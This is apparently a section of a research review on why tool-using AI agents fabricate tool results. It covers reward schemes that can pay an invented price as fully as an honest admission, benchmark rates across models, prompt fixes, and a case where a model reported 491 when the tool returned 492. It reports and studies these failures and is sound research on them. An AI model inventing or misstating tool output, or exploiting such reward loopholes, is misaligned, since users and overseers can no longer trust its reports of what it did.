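Several reward schemes from 2026 penalize bad tool calls. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026), which trains agents for office software, subtracts points for tool names that don't exist. Other schemes reward a model for making no tool call when none is needed. In these cases, *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) gives a reward of 1 for zero tool calls and 0 otherwise. *From Failure to Mastery* (2026) also requires the response to follow a reasoning template.

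If the lamp agent has no price tool, these rules and measures treat its possible responses very differently:

| Rule or measure | Admits it can't look up the price | Calls an irrelevant tool | Invents a price without a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthesize and Reward* | full reward | no reward | full reward |
| *From Failure to Mastery* | correct | wrong | correct |
| Relign's hallucination rate | 0% | 100% | 0% |
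| SimpleToolHalluBench | correct | hallucination | hallucination |

The first two rules would reward an invented price as much as an honest admission, provided the answer followed any required template. A model trained this way could score perfectly on abstention and still fabricate results. Also checking the text of the answer would remove this loophole.

*ToolRLA* (2026) penalizes fabricated data in its reward for a financial agent. A violation subtracts 10 points, while the scores for format and correctness are at most 1 each, so a fabricated value should never be worthwhile if the checker finds it. The checker first searches for forbidden patterns, then uses a small classifier for subtler violations. Patterns can catch certain phrases, but "41 euros" and "38.50 euros" look equally plausible. A checker has to compare the answer with what the tool returned to tell which one is invented.

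*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) trains customer-support agents with a GRPO reward that penalizes factual claims lacking evidence in the agent's own run and rewards covering the question. Without the coverage reward, an agent could avoid unsupported claims by saying very little. Filtering flawed examples out of the fine-tuning data had made the agent more reliable, but its answers covered less.

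Human assessors found unsupported factual claims in 5.0% of answers from the fine-tuned agent and 0.6% from the final GRPO agent. This is the most direct evidence here that a training signal can reduce invented facts in an agent's answers. But the comparison covers the whole GRPO stage, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement. Unsupported claims also include more than fabricated observations, such as facts that the agent remembered from training and did not attribute to a tool.

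The remaining errors can be harder to detect because they start from real tool output. In an example from the paper, an agent retrieves a rule that a status updates within 96 hours after all requirements are met. It then tells the customer, "Your bonus will arrive within 96 hours." The 96-hour figure appears in the tool's output, so a checker that only matched values would accept the claim.

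## Fabricated results observed in trained models

Measurements of trained models can show how much fabrication changes when the weights stay the same and only the interface, the prompt or the tool's reply varies. They can't isolate the effect of a loss mask, because developers rarely publish the masks they used.

### Thirteen models in one interface

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* ran a plain-text test of 13 models with simulated tools, such as a weather service and a calendar. In the runs used to count fabrication, the program changed one argument of the first tool call, for example from London to Manchester. A run counted as fabricated if no tool returned anything and the answer still stated a result that only a tool could have supplied. By a rule-based count, the share of fabricated runs ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These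 percentages are of all such runs, including those that did not fail.

The altered argument can't explain these rates, since a run without a call has no argument to alter. Gemini-2.0-Flash fabricated results in about 51% of the checkable runs both with and without the alteration. The simulated tools don't seem to cause the fabrication either. In a pilot on other tasks, four OpenAI models fabricated results in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

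Models that made fewer calls fabricated more often, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Part of this correlation follows from the definition, because a run that received tool output could not count as fabricated. It is more informative to split the rate in two:

$$P(\text{fabricated}) = P(\text{no call}) \times P(\text{fabricated} \mid \text{no call})$$

The table uses counts by a judge model, which flagged more cases than the rule. Nobody has yet checked either count against human labels.

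| Model | Runs without a call | Fabricated, of runs without a call | Fabricated, of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 95% | 69% | 65.5% |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 77% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 39% | 67% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 24% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15% | 93% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14% | 86% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30% | 27% | 8.0% |

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini fabricated results at almost the same overall rate. GPT-4o-mini often finished without calling the tool, but in those runs it usually didn't make up a result. GPT-4.1-mini nearly always made the call, but invented a result in 28 of the 30 runs where it didn't. A better interface would help both models, but GPT-4.1-mini has more need of training to admit that it has no result.

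All the models used the same interface, so the differences between them must come largely from the models themselves, including their training. The Qwen2.5 results show how hard it is to identify a more specific cause. The 3B, 7B and 14B versions presumably had similar training, yet they finished without a tool call in 30%, 0.5% and 39% of runs, respectively. Size alone doesn't explain this order. The 14B model ran in a compressed version, which may have affected its result.

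### The same weights in another interface

Nearly all the proprietary models' runs without a tool call ended because the program accepted a final answer written in the same response as an action the program had not yet executed. Rejecting such answers could have prevented this more reliably than a stop string on "Observation:".

Qwen2.5-14B called tools far more often in its native function-calling format, where only 6.5% of runs had no call. If the model still invented a result in two-thirds of those runs, its overall fabrication rate would fall from 26% with the plain-text interface to about 4%. The plain-text interface would then account for about five-sixths of this model's fabrication. This is only an estimate, because the study doesn't report the actual fabrication rate in the native format.

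Training could still be a cause. A model's native format is the one its developers trained it to use for tool calls, and in that format it has learned to write a turn-end token after a call. In plain text, it has to follow a format described in the prompt. The improvement may therefore mean that training to stop after a call worked in one format but carried over poorly to another. A developer could fix this by using the native format or by training on several formats.

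### Unusable results that look like successes

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* tested a different situation, in which the model always calls the tool and every call returns the same unusable reply. Each question asks for a value available only from the tool, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. The program forces a call on the first turn and allows more on the next two. The main results cover 688 questions, which Gemini 2.5 Flash answered under several prompts.

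A response counted as dishonest if it stated a value that the reply didn't support or gave a false reason for declining. When the prompt told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned, 14.1% of responses were dishonest, and all but one of these stated an unsupported value. Under a neutral prompt without that instruction, the rate was 10.2%. The table shows the rates for each kind of failure, with 86 questions in each row.

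| Tool's reply | Status shown | Neutral prompt | Prompt to rely on the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | ok | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Value corrupted | ok | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Value outdated or unavailable | ok | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Needed field missing | ok | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| No data | ok | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Reply cut off | ok | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| Server error | error | 1.2% | 0% |
| Timeout | error | 1.2% | 0% |

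With the second prompt, the model was dishonest in none of the 172 cases where the status was "error" and in 97 of the 516 (18.8%) where it was "ok". The weights were the same in both cases, so whatever its training had been, the model could report a failure honestly when the status was "error".

These rates overstate how often the model invented a value. If a lookup returns "#Zx!!" and the model replies "The lamp costs #Zx!!", the benchmark counts a fabrication. This is a serious error, but the model copied the value from the tool's output rather than inventing it. Redacted, corrupted and outdated values, which a model can repeat, account for 75 of the 97 dishonest responses. In the other three "ok" rows, the model had little to copy and was dishonest in 22 of 258 cases (8.5%). In some of those 22 cases, it may have read missing data as zero instead of making up a number.

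Training on successful runs is a plausible explanation for the pattern. In those transcripts, a tool reply with the status "ok" nearly always contains the value, and the model states it in its next turn. A model could learn to look for the value field and repeat its contents without checking that they make sense. Masking observations wouldn't prevent this. Google hasn't published the transcripts it used for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so nobody outside the company can check how many contain an unusable reply marked "ok".

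Users have reported a similar problem in a newer model. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), an unofficial web page, collects complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One user reported that the model invented tool output after some calls in a parallel batch were cancelled or seemed to return nothing. These complaints don't show how often this happens.

### What a line in the prompt changes

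The most effective prompt in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* requires the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" on a line before its answer. Adding this requirement to the prompt that tells the model to rely on the tool cut the number of dishonest responses from 97 to 6 out of 688. It corrected 92 responses and made one worse. Replacing the instruction to rely on the tool with an instruction to verify the tool's reply left 31 dishonest responses.

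The paper attributes the larger effect to giving the model a named state it can choose instead of answering. That is plausible, because a model that has just written "FAILED" is unlikely to state a value on the next line. More than 99% of the responses marked "FAILED" reported the failure honestly, while the responses that left out the status line fabricated a value nearly half the time. But the instruction, which the paper calls a single sentence, is a short paragraph that also lists errors, empty results, nulls, redacted placeholders, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape. The list covers six of the eight kinds of failure in the test, so part of the improvement could come from telling the model what to look for.

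The effect was smaller with the prompts that three agent frameworks supply. The rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1% with CrewAI, from 13.4% to 3.6% with LlamaIndex and from 12.1% to 5.8% with smolagents. None of the nine framework prompts the researchers inspected includes instructions for handling a tool failure.

The paper also reports results for three other models on a smaller set of prompts. Telling the model to rely on the tool raised fabrication by 17.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 15.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 6.2 for gpt-oss-120b, compared with 5.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling it to verify the reply lowered fabrication in all three, but the drop was statistically significant in only two. The paper doesn't give the models' absolute rates, though it says the smaller models had higher ones. The status line seems not to have been tested on other models.

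If a few lines of instruction remove most of the behaviour, the model must already be able to recognize an unusable reply, but its training did not make reporting the failure its default. Further training would only need to change that default, which probably takes fewer examples than teaching a new skill. It would also help where nobody has added the instruction, including under the framework prompts.

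However, training may still have contributed to a problem that a prompt fixes. Training determines what a model does when the prompt doesn't cover a situation, and it could have made honest reporting the default. Either a prompt or a change in training can be enough to remove the same behaviour.

Like OpenAI's tests with broken tools, the benchmark never gives the model a usable reply, so it also can't measure whether the instruction causes needless reports of failure.

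### Tools that are missing in use

Some models claim to have used a tool that they don't have. In April 2025, the research organization Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that had no code tool. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report that the model often claimed to have run code. In one conversation, it said it had used a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. OpenAI's reasoning models made such claims more often than its GPT models did.

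Chowdhury and colleagues had no access to o3's training, but they suggested several ways it could have caused this. One is that o3 learned with tools that were absent in the test. This is plausible because OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini describes models that search the web and run Python while they reason. A model that always had Python during training could usually say "I ran the code" truthfully, but the same statement is a fabrication when the model has no Python. This could happen even with a correct loss mask.

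But missing tools can't be the only cause, because training on mathematics problems without tools also increased tool hallucination in *The Reasoning Trap*. That result fits better with another of Transluce's hypotheses, that rewarding only correct answers encourages a model to guess. OpenAI's later training with broken tools addressed both possibilities because it included missing tools and rewarded honest admissions, so it can't show which change contributed more to the drop in deceptive answers.

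Transluce also pointed out that OpenAI's models lose access to their earlier reasoning when a new turn begins. If a user asks how o3 found a number, the reasoning that produced it is no longer in the context, so the model has to reconstruct what it did. "I ran a script" may be the most plausible account. Agents that replace their history with a summary have the same problem.

For its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran a larger test of how models respond when a tool is missing. It wrote 500 prompts that ask the model to run a command, read a file or query a database when no such tool is connected. Earlier Claude models "frequently emitted fabricated tool-call and tool-result blocks". This is the clearest published observation of models generating tool results themselves, and Verma's handbook warned that training on tool output would cause this. Mythos Preview instead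 responded that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative, such as a command the user could run.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card, reports that Mythos Preview avoided hallucinating on 84.8% of these prompts, compared with 61.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best earlier model. *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026) reports that the later Claude Opus 4.7 reached 89.5%. The caption of Anthropic's chart calls the values hallucination rates, which would make Mythos Preview the worst model. *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest* suggests that this label is a mistake, and the card's text supports that explanation.

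Anthropic selected the prompts for their tendency to make Claude Opus 4.6 hallucinate, so they overstate that model's hallucination rate. A new model would look better by comparison even if it hallucinated just as often on other prompts. This selection has less effect on the 23-point gap between Haiku 4.5 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic describes honesty as a core aim of its training, but doesn't say which change in training produced the improvement. The fabricated blocks could come from training loss on tool output, a poorly trained turn-end token, rewards for guessing, or tool logs in the pretraining data.

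### When a model prefers its own prediction

A model can also replace a result that a tool did return. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic reports that the model sometimes misstated a tool's output when the output was wrong or surprising. In one test, the correct answer to a mathematics problem was 491, but Anthropic made the tool return 492. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491.

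Anthropic traced this answer with an attribution graph, a map of how features inside the model contribute to its output. The model had computed 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool. When it wrote the answer, a mechanism that retrieved the 491 outweighed one that copied the 492 from the tool's output. Anthropic concludes that the model didn't set out to deceive. But the model seems to have registered that its report was false. Features linked to deception became active just after it wrote 491, and when Anthropic had the model write the user's next message, it produced questions such as "are you sure the output is 491?".

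This case connects prediction to fabrication more directly than any of the training experiments. The model had a good prediction of what the tool should return and used it in place of the real result. An observation loss might make this more common, because it rewards a model for working out a result before it arrives. This is only a conjecture, because solving mathematics problems also teaches a model to work out answers in advance, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether it trained Opus 4.6 on tool output.

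Ordinary agent transcripts may do little to correct the problem. When a calculator returns the number that the model would have predicted, copying the number and recalling it give the same answer and the same loss, so training doesn't favour either. Training favours copying only when the model can't predict the result, as with the lamp's price, so examples with surprising tool outputs would separate the two mechanisms. The right response to 492 would be to report it accurately and add that it looks wrong.

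### Training, interface and prompt compared

The measurements can be grouped by whether the model itself changed:

| Change | Same weights? | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text to native function calls, Qwen2.5-14B | yes | runs without a call | 39% | 6.5% |
| Simulated to real tools, four OpenAI models | yes | fabricated runs | 13.8% | 11.6% |
| "ok" to "error" status, Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | dishonest responses | 18.8% | 0% |
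| Status line in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | dishonest responses | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Mythos Preview | no | hallucinations with missing tools | 38.2% | 15.2% |
| o3 to gpt-5-thinking | no | deceptive answers with broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |

The rows measure different things, so the sizes of the effects can't be used to rank the causes. Changes outside the model can remove most of the failures in some tests, and newer models can do much better with the same prompt. Each of the last two rows compares models that differ in many ways, so neither isolates the effect of honesty training, let alone that of the loss mask.

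Training also doesn't explain a fixed percentage of fabrication, because the effects of training and the prompt depend on each other. Suppose a model fabricates results after 14% of unusable replies, and either a status line in the prompt or extra training would lower this to 1%. Each would seem to account for 13 of the 14 percentage points, although together they can't remove more than 14.

To find out what a mask contributes, researchers would need to know how developers trained the models they test. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, lists the training data and methods of both as undisclosed. Even public weights don't reveal which tokens counted in the loss. Researchers could look for indirect signs of a mask by comparing how well a base model and its fine-tuned version predict real tool output. Zhang and colleagues found that masked fine-tuning made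 such predictions worse, so a drop would be consistent with a mask. But other kinds of training could cause the same drop, and a drop wouldn't show whether the mask had made the model more or less likely to invent a result.
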